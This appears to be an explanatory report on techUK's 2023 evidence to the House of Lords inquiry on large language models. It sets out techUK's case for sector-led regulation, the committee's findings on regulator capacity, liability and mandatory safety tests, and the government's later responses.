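# techUK's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

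## The inquiry and what techUK submitted to it

In 2023 techUK, the UK's largest technology trade association, asked the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee to support the government's plan for regulating artificial intelligence. Under that plan, existing regulators would get more money and apply proportionate rules, and a central team would coordinate them. The committee backed that general approach in its report of 2 February 2024. But it also found the regulators underpowered, called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, warned that a few commercial interests could shape the rules in their own favour, and ranked near-term risks above catastrophic ones.

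The inquiry concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) treats them as one kind of foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that companies can build many different products on. The committee's examples were OpenAI's GPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA. Companies that build such models are upstream developers, while companies that use them in their own products, such as a bank that runs its customer service chatbot on someone else's model, are downstream. The committee chose LLMs because they made a "comparatively contained case study" of the issues that generative AI raises.

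### What the committee could do, and what it did

Lords select committees investigate specialist subjects and, unlike most Commons committees, do not shadow a government department, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The committee running this inquiry covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. It had 13 members at the time of the report, and the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston was its chair. According to UK Parliament's *Lords select committees*, a committee gathers evidence, studies it in private, agrees a report and publishes it, after which the government responds and the House may debate the report.

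A Lords select committee can make recommendations, but it cannot legislate or direct regulators. The government has undertaken to reply to select committee reports within two months when possible, though ministers are free to reject the recommendations. Replies are often late. In a written answer in March 2026, the Leader of the House, Baroness Smith of Basildon, counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that the government had not answered within the recommended time (House of Lords, 2026).

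The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee invited written evidence from 7 July to 5 September 2023 in *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023). Stowell promised a "sober look at the evidence" and was already warning that the most frightening predictions about AI should not distract from more pressing concerns. The committee wanted to know what had to happen over the next one to three years.

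The committee's call for evidence contained six questions. The first was about how LLMs would develop, and the other five touched on regulation or risk. The committee asked what the greatest opportunities and risks would be over the next three years, and how it should think about risk. It asked how adequately the government's March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation dealt with LLMs, and whether they needed a tailored approach. It also asked what would follow if open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, became widespread.

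The fourth question was whether the UK's regulators had the expertise and resources to respond to LLMs and, if not, what should be done. A footnote narrowed this mainly to four bodies: Ofcom, which regulates communications; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The remaining questions covered the choice between regulatory and non-regulatory measures, when in an AI system's life intervention works best, the risk of unintended consequences, and the UK's position relative to the EU, the US and China.

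The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. According to the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, it took its last oral evidence on 28 November 2023, from the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and two officials. In December members met small businesses at the London offices of the software firm Intuit and visited Google and University College London. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised the committee throughout the inquiry. The committee published its report as HL Paper 54.

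Ministers took three months to answer the committee's report. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published their reply on 2 May 2024, together with a letter in which Stowell called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". The inquiry formally closed on 21 November 2024, the day the House debated the report. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the record of that debate, begins with Stowell's motion that the House take note of the report.

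### techUK and its members

Katherine Holden, who led techUK's work on data analytics, digital identity and AI, appeared at the fifth evidence session, on 17 October 2023. She shared the panel with Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the effects of AI and data on society. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Holden says techUK has around 1,000 members, from FTSE 100 companies to start-ups, and that around two-thirds are small or medium-sized firms.

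It has grown a little since. In its membership brochure techUK (2026) claims over 1,100 members, of which over 700 are small or medium-sized, so the proportion has hardly moved. (The association's website is more cautious about the smaller firms: techUK's *Our board* has "more than 600".)

Some of techUK's members are very large companies. In a January 2026 notice about a government skills programme, it named Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as members. A leadership committee has steered the association's AI work and agreed its priorities since August 2024. The committee's representatives, listed in techUK (2024), include people from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei, alongside consultancies, law firms, the drug company GSK and several small AI businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but it covers only the committee, not the whole membership. Upstream developers and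 their downstream customers therefore belong to the same association, and a rule that moves duties from one group to the other would not please both.

techUK is an experienced lobbyist. For 2025, it counted 47 engagements with ministers, 283 meetings with civil servants, 80 engagements with MPs, peers and other political figures, and responses to more than 100 government consultations. Some of its members also gave the committee their own evidence. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each gave written and oral evidence, and IBM sent a witness. The January 2026 notice also lists Intuit, which hosted the small-business meeting, as a techUK member. Before asking the panel the first substantive question, Lord Kamall declared that he had sat on techUK's Brexit advisory panel, which the committee recorded as an unpaid post.

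### The White Paper

Most of the members' questions to Holden and her fellow witnesses related to the White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, the government proposed five principles for developing and using AI in every sector. The Publishers Association reproduced them in its response to the government's consultation, *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation PA consultation response* (2023). The first principle is that AI should be safe, secure and robust, the second that it should be appropriately transparent and explainable, and the third that it should be fair. The fourth is that someone should govern how an organisation uses AI and be accountable for the results. The fifth is that people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it and have it put right. All five are broad and would need a good deal of interpretation before a company could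 follow them.

Existing regulators were to do that interpretation. The principles were non-statutory, meaning Parliament would pass no AI act to put them into force, and the government would not create a single AI regulator. The medicines regulator would work out what safety or fairness required of AI in a medical device, and the FCA would do the same for an insurer or a bank. This is usually called sector-led regulation, which is slightly misleading. Ostmann pointed out to the committee that the CMA and the ICO already work across all sectors, each on its own issue, and that the White Paper's real contrast was between using existing regulators and setting up something new.

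Under a scheme of this kind, dozens of regulators may interpret the same principle differently, or each may assume that a particular risk is another's responsibility. The government's answer was to create central functions, teams within government that would coordinate the regulators, assess risks across sectors and scan for new ones. The UK Government's *AI regulation* (2023) described a central function to "coordinate, oversee, and evaluate" the whole framework.

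These teams did not yet exist when the White Paper came out, and the government planned to build them in stages. According to techUK's summary, *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI*, the government would encourage regulators to publish guidance within twelve months and would agree partnerships to deliver the first central functions. The first functions would start work only after that. The White Paper also left open whether they should sit in a government unit or an independent body, and Holden would later argue for an independent body.

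The consultation ran for twelve weeks and closed on 21 June 2023, sixteen days before the Lords committee issued its call for evidence. The government received over 400 responses and had not yet replied to them when Holden appeared in October. She therefore gave evidence on a proposal whose details were still unsettled. techUK had given the government its views on the same proposal a few months earlier.

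### Whether techUK sent anything in writing

On the available evidence, techUK did not send the inquiry a written submission, although large trade bodies normally send them to select committees. The Confederation of British Industry, the Startup Coalition and the Publishers Association all sent one to this inquiry.

The main evidence that techUK made no written submission is the list of witnesses in Appendix 2 of HL Paper 54. Two asterisks mark a witness who gave both oral and written evidence, and one asterisk marks a witness who gave oral evidence "and did not submit any written evidence". The committee printed the list twice, in order of appearance and alphabetically, and put a single asterisk against techUK both times. The alphabetical list also gives written submissions reference numbers, from LLM0001 to LLM0120, but techUK has no number.

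The list contains mistakes. Stability AI has one asterisk in the first version and two in the second, where it also has a reference number. Hayleigh Bosher, a specialist in intellectual property law at Brunel University, has two asterisks in the first version and one in the second, although she has two reference numbers. The Ada Lovelace Institute has two asterisks in both versions but no reference number. One reference number, LLM0012, has no name beside it.

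LLM0012, the only number missing from the run of 120, is more likely to have been the Ada Lovelace Institute's submission than a lost one from techUK. At the October hearing, Lord Kamall quoted a point from the institute's evidence to Birtwistle, who accepted it as the institute's view, so the committee apparently had a document from the institute. If that document was LLM0012, no number is left for a techUK submission. This is an inference from the numbering, and it can't rule out a submission that the committee received but neither numbered nor published.

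Lateness would not explain an absence either. Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation that works on digital regulation, apologised to the committee for missing the deadline, but the committee still entered its paper in the record as LLM0096. Carnegie UK also published the paper on its own website. The committee seems to have catalogued letters too. Stowell wrote to ten regulators on 14 September and they replied in October, according to UK Parliament's dated list of the inquiry's papers. The ten numbers from LLM0098 to LLM0107 belong to the same ten regulators. Since even letters sent weeks after the deadline seem to have been numbered, a techUK paper would very probably have been numbered too.

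techUK's publications from the time also suggest that it made no submission to the inquiry. On the day the committee reported, techUK posted a summary, *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, which gives the dates of the call for evidence and outlines the main recommendations but doesn't mention a submission from techUK. By contrast, its article on the government's reply to the White Paper consultation, *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI*, mentions that techUK's response was among the 400.

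That response also explains the one remark in the transcript that suggests a written submission. Baroness Featherstone had asked what the White Paper's central support function would need to do. Holden cited a passage of the White Paper from memory, then said "In our response, you may have seen", and listed the skills techUK wanted the function to have, among them auditing, law and AI ethics. He most likely meant the consultation response, since he was discussing the function's staffing and thought committee members might have seen the document. Lord Kamall's earlier comment that techUK "has said that it is happy" with the context-specific approach fits the same document, although he could have learned the association's view elsewhere.

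The record of techUK's evidence is therefore the corrected transcript of 17 October 2023, questions 37 to 45. Holden was answering members' questions, often after another witness had spoken, whereas the Oxford Internet Institute's *written evidence (LLM0074)*, by Bean, Kirk and colleagues, is a prepared response to the committee's call. Nobody asked her about copyright, to which the committee later gave a whole chapter, and techUK's evidence contains no position on it.

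## techUK's case for regulation by existing regulators

Holden argued that existing regulators should decide how to regulate AI because they know their own fields, the laws that already apply there and how companies are using the technology. She told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the White Paper's approach was "proportionate, risk-based and outcomes-focused" and concluded that AI should be regulated sector by sector. Her answer was brief, and Ostmann, who had answered the same question just before her, gave some of the reasoning her case needs.

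### From the risk to the regulator

The case starts from the idea that an LLM's risks depend on how it is used. Ostmann's example was that using an LLM to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment. One model could do both, but its mistakes would be more serious in medicine, where they could injure a patient.

A risk-based approach would therefore put stricter rules on the medical use. The rules would be proportionate if they burdened a company no more than the possible harm justifies. For example, a medical product might need clinical evidence before a hospital could buy it, while a poetry app would need no approval. The rules would be outcomes-focused if they set a result, such as safe advice for patients, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Much British regulation already works like this. Ostmann mentioned the CMA's work on fake customer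 reviews, where the rules concern the effect on consumers rather than any particular technology.

If the risk depends on how an LLM is used, its regulator has to understand that use. Holden said that existing regulators know the rules within their remits and how companies apply AI in their areas, so they can tell where the gaps are. The medicines regulator, for instance, knows what evidence it requires for a medical device and could see where an LLM doesn't fit. A new AI regulator would have to learn this field by field, and companies would have one more regulator to deal with.

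Holden also thought this approach would cope better with rapid change. Lord Griffiths had worried that the technology would have moved on by the time Parliament passed a law. Holden replied that the White Paper's framework could "flex and move with the times". Regulators can reinterpret a non-statutory principle, and the government can issue new guidance on it, without waiting for an act of Parliament.

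### The comparison with the EU

Holden contrasted this with the EU, which was then negotiating its AI Act, a single law for all sectors. The act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some, including emotion recognition in the workplace, as techUK explained in a later article. A general-purpose model is hard to classify this way because it has no single use. Holden told the committee that generative AI's arrival had caused "a lot of scrambling around" in the EU as lawmakers updated their work. She thought the UK was future-proofing its approach.

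Holden's comparison has some merit. The White Paper defined AI by two characteristics, autonomy and adaptability, and techUK pointed out in March 2023 that LLMs met the definition. But the UK had also started later. The European Commission proposed its act in April 2021, before the boom in generative AI, whereas the White Paper came out four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

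The British government had promised a roadmap for AI regulation within six months of the White Paper, but by 17 October it was late. Birtwistle said that foundation models had "slightly disrupted" the timetable. Ostmann told the committee that the EU's draft would require developers to give downstream companies the information they needed to check the systems they were using. The UK had no such requirement.

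techUK did not want the UK to depart from EU rules everywhere. Neil Ross, its associate director for policy, had explained its position to MPs in July, in the European Scrutiny Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He wanted "divergence for advantage", with data and AI as the obvious candidates, and "convergence for convenience" on matters such as the CE mark on electronic goods, where a shared standard makes trade easier. He thought the UK's approach to AI better than the EU's, provided that regulators had enough resources.

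Ross called regulation a small part of a company's decision about where to locate, alongside skills, infrastructure and access to markets. This rather weakens any argument that flexible rules alone would bring AI companies to Britain. He also said the industry had advised the government to keep people's right to a review of an automated decision, because companies would struggle to sell systems that nobody trusted.

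### techUK's conditions

Lord Kamall described techUK as "happy" with the White Paper's approach, but Holden said the approach would succeed only if regulators had the capacity and capability for their new role. This would require more money, which she hoped to see in the budget that November.

Baroness Featherstone pressed the witnesses for a funding figure. Birtwistle had said that regulators in fields such as aviation, medicines and food receive tens of millions of pounds a year, and that the government should plan for AI on that scale. Holden accepted this as "the ballpark", but the exchange didn't settle who would get the money. Birtwistle was comparing AI with what individual regulators receive, while Holden wanted support for about 95 regulators and a central function. Shared equally among 95 regulators, £50 million would give each little more than £500,000.

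Holden also wanted every regulator to use one definition of high-risk AI, because she thought separate definitions would cause "considerable confusion". A bank's lending model, for example, might be high-risk under the ICO's definition but not the FCA's, and the bank would have to guess which safeguards to build. For similar reasons, she asked for concrete guidance on putting the White Paper's five principles into practice. The central function would do both jobs, which she put at the top of its long list of tasks.

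Specialists for that function are in short supply, so techUK was open to secondments, placement schemes, advisory committees and rotating seats. Holden suggested checking what regulators were already doing before giving the centre new work, since nearly all of them scan for new risks in some form. Lord Hall feared that if many bodies did this separately, their findings would not reach the people who needed them. Holden didn't mind where the scanning happened as long as the government made clear who was responsible for it and for passing on the results.

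Her most demanding condition was independence. She said techUK's members wanted a "meaningfully independent" central function that was free from the influence of ministers and the electoral timetable and answered almost directly to Parliament. The reasons were commercial. A general election was approaching, and a new minister might close a team inside a department or change its priorities. Companies deciding whether to invest in the UK wanted some certainty that the same body would keep doing the same job.

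Holden conceded that making the function independent by putting it on a statutory footing would take more resources and parliamentary time. This is awkward for techUK's wider case. Part of the White Paper's attraction was that it needed no new law, but the body Holden considered key to its success would need one. Neither of the other witnesses objected to independence. Birtwistle could not see many disadvantages, and Ostmann said that regulators had strongly favoured it when the Alan Turing Institute interviewed them.

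### Existing powers, and a review before new ones

Baroness Harding asked how to improve regulators' oversight of LLMs. Holden, who had consulted techUK's members on this, said that many regulators already had sufficient powers, though capacity was "perhaps another thing". She gave the example of the ICO, which had recently issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its generative AI chatbot. The ICO did not need an AI act to do this, because data protection law applies to chatbots that handle personal information as it does to other software.

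Holden accepted that regulators might need additional powers, but she first wanted an in-depth review to establish which risks of LLMs were new and how far existing regulation dealt with them. She thought the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's team for research on advanced models, could do much of this work with industry and civil society. Harding asked whether each regulator should do its own review, and Holden said the review probably had to happen centrally.

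It makes sense to look for gaps before filling them, since a hasty law may duplicate an existing one. But earlier in the session Holden had admitted that some of the 95 or so regulators lacked capacity or "have not even thought about AI". Such a regulator can't know whether its powers are sufficient. techUK's members may not have known either, since Holden said they worked particularly with the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, which are among the regulators best prepared for AI. Birtwistle replied that what Holden had said was true of perhaps five or six regulators.

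The Snap case supports a fairly narrow claim because it was a provisional step by one strong regulator. It involved a company that offered a chatbot to the public, so it shows little about what a regulator could demand of an upstream developer. When Harding asked directly about upstream developers, Holden answered that the central function could look at the whole supply chain and clarify which regulator was responsible for a problem. She did not say whether any regulator could make a developer change its model.

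She also recommended AI assurance, which means checking, often through an outside party, that a system is as safe and reliable as it should be. AI assurance was still at an early stage almost three years later. In June 2026 the government chose techUK to lead the industry advisory group of its AI assurance consortium. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, organisations wanted assurance, but the profession to deliver it credibly did not yet exist.

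Google DeepMind and the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, also gave evidence to the inquiry and took a similar position to techUK on regulation. The UK government also counted Google DeepMind and start-ups among its supporters in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its reply to the White Paper consultation. Computer Weekly reported that Bea Longworth, who works on government affairs at the chipmaker Nvidia, told an event that techUK's members generally saw the White Paper as a "very balanced middle ground" between the EU and the US. Support from large developers is not surprising, because the White Paper was mainly about the use of AI and required little of the companies that build it.

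### techUK's position before and after the hearing

techUK had favoured this kind of regulation since before ChatGPT. In a position paper on AI governance, techUK (2022) called for a "proportionate, innovation-friendly and effective" regime, with requirements that varied according to risk. When the White Paper appeared a year later, the association said that it reflected techUK's own recommendations.

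While the White Paper consultation was open, techUK made several of the requests that Holden repeated in October. Its *Five urgent actions needed on AI by UK Government* (2023), published on 30 May, urged the Treasury to commit money to regulators immediately. It also asked the government to clarify the roles of its AI bodies and to teach regulators how to apply the principles. It did not ask for an independent central function.

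Two weeks later techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. His remarks appear in the Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023). He still described the central function as something to build "within Government", but added that nobody knew what it might become. Holden's call for a body that reported almost directly to Parliament went much further.

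Walker was readier than Holden to admit that the White Paper's plan had a gap on foundation models. He supported what he called a federated approach, in which many regulators each deal with their own risks. But he said that everybody kept asking whether there was a role for "more fundamental harder regulation" at the centre, and that on this question the White Paper was "behind the debate already". He did not say that techUK wanted such regulation. His position is compatible with that of Holden, who four months later stressed the powers that regulators already had and the need for a review before they received more.

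The government answered the consultation in February 2024 and gave techUK part of what it wanted. It promised regulators £10 million for tools and research, and a central function, though one inside government. techUK welcomed the response, urged ministers to deliver both quickly and asked them to identify gaps in the regulatory system. It did not repeat Holden's call for independence in its statement. It also reported, without objecting, that the government would explore binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose models.

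Twelve regulators published their plans for AI on 30 April 2024. techUK thought the ICO's plan began to show the benefits of the UK's flexible approach over the EU's more prescriptive law. But it found the medicines and equality regulators badly short of resources, and complained that the £10 million would help with individual projects without raising overall funding. It suggested that regulators could share experts and computing capacity if more money was not coming soon.

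techUK's members remained wary of new AI rules. In August that year, techUK (2024) told the government that most of the members who had contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code of practice on the cyber security of AI.

In 2025 and 2026 techUK mostly commented on particular laws and said little about whether the UK should have a general AI act. In 2025 it opposed attempts in the Lords to add clauses on AI and copyright to a data bill, calling them piecemeal and asking ministers to finish considering the responses to their consultation first. But in March 2026 it argued for a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy protected works to train AI without a licence. This exception would require a change in the law, so techUK's caution about legislation evidently did not extend to removing an obstacle for AI developers.

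techUK's response to the medicines regulator in February 2026 was closer to Holden's original case. It suggested a fast route to approval for low-risk medical AI and a fuller one for higher-risk products, applying the distinction between the poem and the treatment recommendation within a single sector. techUK said that the existing framework needed significant reform, and passed on a warning that restrictive reforms might fail unless the regulator had enough capacity.

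The government's legislative programme of 13 May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). techUK's (2026) bill-by-bill analysis of the programme did not mention the omission. techUK was more interested in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen the duty of key regulators to weigh investment and growth alongside protection. The bill would also create sandboxes, which suspend particular rules for a time so that companies can try out products in a live market. techUK wanted these extended to AI but warned that not all earlier sandboxes had been useful.

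techUK's emphasis has changed since 2023. It still supports regulation by existing bodies and still worries about their capacity, but it now also presses them to make more room for growth. In its 2026 analysis, techUK did not mention the independent central function that Holden had described. It was still suspicious of EU rules, and cautioned ministers against "passive acceptance of Brussels' regulatory trajectory" as they rebuilt relations with the EU.

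By December 2026 a dedicated AI law looked no closer. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government intended to seek international agreement on AI safeguards first, through its 2027 G20 presidency, although it faced pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Holden had also called global standards fundamental, citing a comparison with climate change, where one country's efforts achieve little if another does something harmful. But she had wanted work on global standards to continue alongside funding and coordinating UK regulators.

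## Are existing regulators and voluntary commitments enough?

techUK and the committee agreed on the general design of AI regulation. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted Holden's description of a proportionate British approach and recommended that the UK "forge its own path" between the EU, the US and China. It cited techUK again, with the Ada Lovelace Institute, on the need for well-resourced central functions. It also concluded that extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs was "not currently appropriate", because the technology was too new and a law might stifle innovation.

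Some witnesses wanted legislation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued that developers should not get a "free pass" and that medical and airline rules showed that fast-moving technical fields could be regulated. The Glenlead Centre warned that without its own law the UK would become a "rule-taker", because companies would follow the stricter rules of other countries. The committee thought that acting too early and acting too late were both dangerous. It cited an 1865 act that required someone to walk in front of each car with a red flag, and the seatbelt, which drivers did not have to wear until 1983, almost a century after it was invented. Wider legislation on AI was outside the inquiry's scope, so the committee did not decide whether the UK should have a general AI act.

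### Powers that stop at the user

Holden claimed that regulators already have sufficient powers, but that depends on which company they need to use them against. In the October transcript of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ostmann said that many regulators could not reach upstream developers.

He explained that a sector regulator usually has a perimeter, a defined set of companies that it regulates. The FCA's perimeter includes banks and insurers, which mostly use AI systems that others have developed. If a bank builds its customer service chatbot on ChatGPT, the FCA can hold the bank responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, and the bank can't pass that responsibility to its supplier. But the bank may be unable to find out how the developer trained the model or what data it used. The CMA and the ICO can regulate developers, but only on issues within their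 remits. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the committee that no regulator was directly responsible for several problems that LLMs cause in every sector, such as inaccuracy and bias.

Birtwistle gave the example of the medicines regulator, which is unusual because it can look all the way up the supply chain. Suppose a company builds a medical device on a foundation model, and other companies use the same model in a recruitment tool and a bank's chatbot. If the model discriminates against some groups of people, the medicines regulator can tell the model's developer to prevent this in the medical device. It can't demand the same change for the recruitment tool or the chatbot, so the developer could correct the medical version and leave the others unchanged. The FCA might then take up the problem with the bank. Nobody would be responsible for doing the same for the recruitment tool because,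 as Birtwistle pointed out, the UK has no recruitment or employment regulator.

This is a serious objection to Holden's claim, and her suggestion that the central function could clarify which regulator was responsible doesn't really answer it. A coordinator could ensure that the FCA and the medicines regulator both knew about a fault, but it couldn't give either power over the developer. Ostmann also mentioned people who use freely available models at home and don't belong to any regulated organisation. He thought dealing with malicious use by them would require other kinds of law.

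Holden's claim has some support from regulators. The ICO told the committee in November that it could operate across the "entirety of the value chain", and the Equality and Human Rights Commission thought it could too. The committee was less sure about the Commission, which might have to ask a company using a model for information that only the developer had.

Holden was also more open to upstream rules than her remark about powers suggests. She said she agreed "completely" with Ostmann about the importance of registries, auditing, standards and assurance. He had just described a proposal to require any company that developed an LLM to register it in a central database, which would be a new duty on upstream developers. She did not say whether techUK would accept this as a legal requirement.

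### The survey of ten regulators

The committee carried out a small review of its own. It asked ten regulators how prepared they were to apply the White Paper and published their staffing figures in its report. Seven of the ten gave these numbers, in full-time equivalents:

| Regulator | AI governance staff | Data scientists and other technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | None dedicated, but more than 20 on related work | 60 |
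| FCA | No separate figure | More than 75, plus 3 in its AI Lab |
| CMA | None dedicated | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists |
| ICO | 9 | No separate figure |
| Medicines regulator | 1.5 | 2 |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |

The figures are only a rough guide because the regulators did not all count the same things. The Bank of England reported 82 data scientists, but most worked on monetary policy or in its banking supervision arm, and it had only 1.5 people on AI regulation. Even so, the gap between Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission is too large to be explained by differences in counting. The committee expected the commission to face growing difficulties over bias in AI, but found that it had too little money to pursue legal remedies.

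techUK's members worked mainly with the top four regulators, which helps to explain the members' confidence in existing powers. The committee surveyed only ten of the 90 or so regulators, so we can learn little about the rest from its evidence.

The survey also found that several regulators could not readily obtain information from developers or inspect an AI system on site at a company using it, and many lacked the expertise for a technical audit. Their powers to impose sanctions varied so much that companies in different sectors might face different penalties for causing similar harm. Giving regulators more money, techUK's main request, would therefore not have been enough.

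The central functions were also small. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the committee that 23 people worked in them, 10 on evaluating risk and 13 on analysis, coordination and delivery. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, Ofcom's Yih-Choung Teh still did not know what "shape" the coordination team would take. The committee called the pace inadequate and blamed the government's choice of priorities.

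The committee and techUK wanted nearly the same thing here, but the committee did not adopt techUK's proposal for an independent central function. It asked the department to give its own teams more resources and to publish an update on their staffing and progress. Its report refers to "Government-led" support teams and does not discuss moving them out of the department. The committee didn't explain why, but it may have considered speed, since an independent body would have taken longer to set up.

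### Standard powers and a review of liability

Without waiting for the review that techUK had proposed, the committee recommended standardised powers for the main regulators to gather information about AI systems and audit them, and sanctions strong enough to deter "egregious wrongdoing". It also asked the central functions and regulators to publish guidance quickly on issues outside any one regulator's remit.

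The committee then turned to liability, which Holden had not discussed. The Alan Turing Institute described a "many hands" problem, in which so many companies contribute to an LLM product that it is hard to say who should pay when it causes harm. A developer might train a model, a second company adapt it and a third sell it to a hospital. If the product gives a patient dangerous advice, any of them could have caused the problem.

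Companies disagreed about who should be responsible for a model's risks, depending on whether they developed models or used them. Microsoft argued that developers could not mitigate the risks of many downstream uses because they had little visibility of them. Zoë Webster of BT, a downstream user, worried that her company would be held accountable for a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on". She said this uncertainty was limiting adoption. Both arguments are reasonable, which may be one reason techUK, which represents both kinds of company, said little about the subject.

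John McDermid, a professor who gave evidence on safety, compared LLMs with aircraft. In aviation, liability ultimately lies with the manufacturer unless a customer has made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. He didn't think the comparison was exact, because companies often customise a model after buying access to it, but he thought LLMs were "far too complex to transfer liability to the user". He suggested that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, should examine the question. The committee agreed and concluded that developers bore some responsibility for their products. It asked the government for an initial position and a timetable.

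### Mandatory safety tests

The committee's most ambitious recommendation was mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, mainly to guard against catastrophic risk. Developers would share the results with the government, which would have the power to suspend a model's release, recall it from the market, order websites to take it down or make developers follow safety recommendations. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, would develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society. Holden's evidence contains no such proposal.

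At the time, the government relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early access to their models for safety research, and more pledges followed at the AI Safety Summit in November. The committee welcomed these commitments but thought it "naïve" to rely on them in the long term.

The committee worried that the people who made the voluntary commitments might leave. The recent upheaval at OpenAI had shown that a company's leadership can change suddenly, and new leaders might not share their predecessors' views. The committee also doubted that relations between governments and technology companies would stay friendly, given 25 years of controversy and litigation. The agreements covered only a few companies, and Viscount Camrose acknowledged that the government had none with Chinese developers,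 although China was likely to produce highly capable models.

The committee could not find a clear power to act against a developer who refused to cooperate. Camrose suggested that a developer who released a dangerous model might break an existing rule and face a sanction. But there were no safety benchmarks with legal standing, and it was unclear who was liable. The Health and Safety Executive and some other bodies have comparable powers over products, but the committee thought none of them suited a technology with so many uses. Camrose accepted that any gap would be evidence for further regulation.

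The tests also faced practical objections. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser had told the committee that no AI test yet approximated even the first stage of a medical trial, so ministers would have had to make a test compulsory before anyone knew how to design it. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs the audit firm Holistic AI, expected it to be hard to agree on what counted as a pass. The government would also have had to decide which models to test. Possible criteria included size, computing power, cost and capability, and the committee thought capability was the most useful but the hardest to measure.

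Tests could also protect large developers from competition. A company the size of Google can afford a long safety assessment more easily than a start-up, and large technology companies had led many of the calls for testing. The committee insisted that the criteria not create undue market barriers, particularly for providers of open models. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, but it might also miss a small but dangerous model. Take-down orders would have limited effect on open models because people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies.

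The committee's position on legislation is a little awkward because it rejected extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs, but the powers it recommended to suspend or recall a model would almost certainly need an act of Parliament. The two recommendations are compatible if the committee objected only to extensive legislation, not to any LLM legislation at all. A short act on the most dangerous models would not be the comprehensive LLM law that the committee opposed, but it would go well beyond a non-statutory framework.

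In its summary of the report, techUK listed the mandatory tests, the new powers and the liability review without saying whether it agreed with them.

### The government's response in 2024

The government initially told the media that it did "not accept" the committee's findings, as Stowell (2024) later reminded Michelle Donelan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary. When Donelan appeared before the committee a few days after the report came out, members asked why her department had rejected findings that had so much in common with its own policy, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

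The formal response, which Donelan (2024) sent to Stowell in April, was much friendlier. It also conceded much of Birtwistle's argument, a notable admission from the government that had written the White Paper. The government's early findings were that companies using AI might be "on the hook" for risks that arose during a model's development and that they could neither understand nor reduce. The government also found that the limits of existing laws and regulatory powers could make it "hard to hold AI developers to account".

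Donelan's proposed remedies were cautious. She promised to review the gaps in regulators' existing powers and remits rather than offer standardised powers, which was closer to what Holden had asked for. She said legal experts would look at liability, but did not mention the Law Commission. She admitted that the £10 million already promised to regulators would not be a "fix all". By comparison, the government had put £100 million into the AI Safety Institute. A team in the department was already assessing AI risks, and formal structures for coordinating regulators were to follow.

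She agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough for ever and that some binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models would "ultimately" be necessary, but said the government would not legislate until it understood the risks better. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost the general election that July.

In her reply of 2 May, Stowell pressed the government on copyright, market competition and regulatory capture. She welcomed its work to "develop safety tests for high-risk models" but did not mention making the tests mandatory or object to the government's weaker version of them. She also did not mention the power to recall a model, the Law Commission or the regulators' powers, though a letter is not a full statement of a committee's views.

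The testing arrangements were far from what the committee had proposed. In a further letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) wrote that the AI Safety Institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. She added that before legislating, ministers would have to consider whether new measures would unduly dampen innovation and competition.

### From a promised bill to international principles

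The Labour government seemed ready to go further. On 21 November 2024, during the House of Lords debate on the report, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said the government would introduce binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. A bill would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, after an extensive consultation. Existing regulators would continue to oversee the use of AI in each sector, as techUK preferred.

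Vallance was less clear about what the bill would require. When peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he replied that the voluntary model was "the correct one" because large companies wanted to come to the institute. He had some evidence for this, since the institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of them before release, and had that week published a detailed report on its tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These companies had kept cooperating for longer than the committee's warnings might have suggested. But the committee had worried about what would happen if a company stopped cooperating or had never agreed to, and successful tests of willing companies don't resolve that concern.

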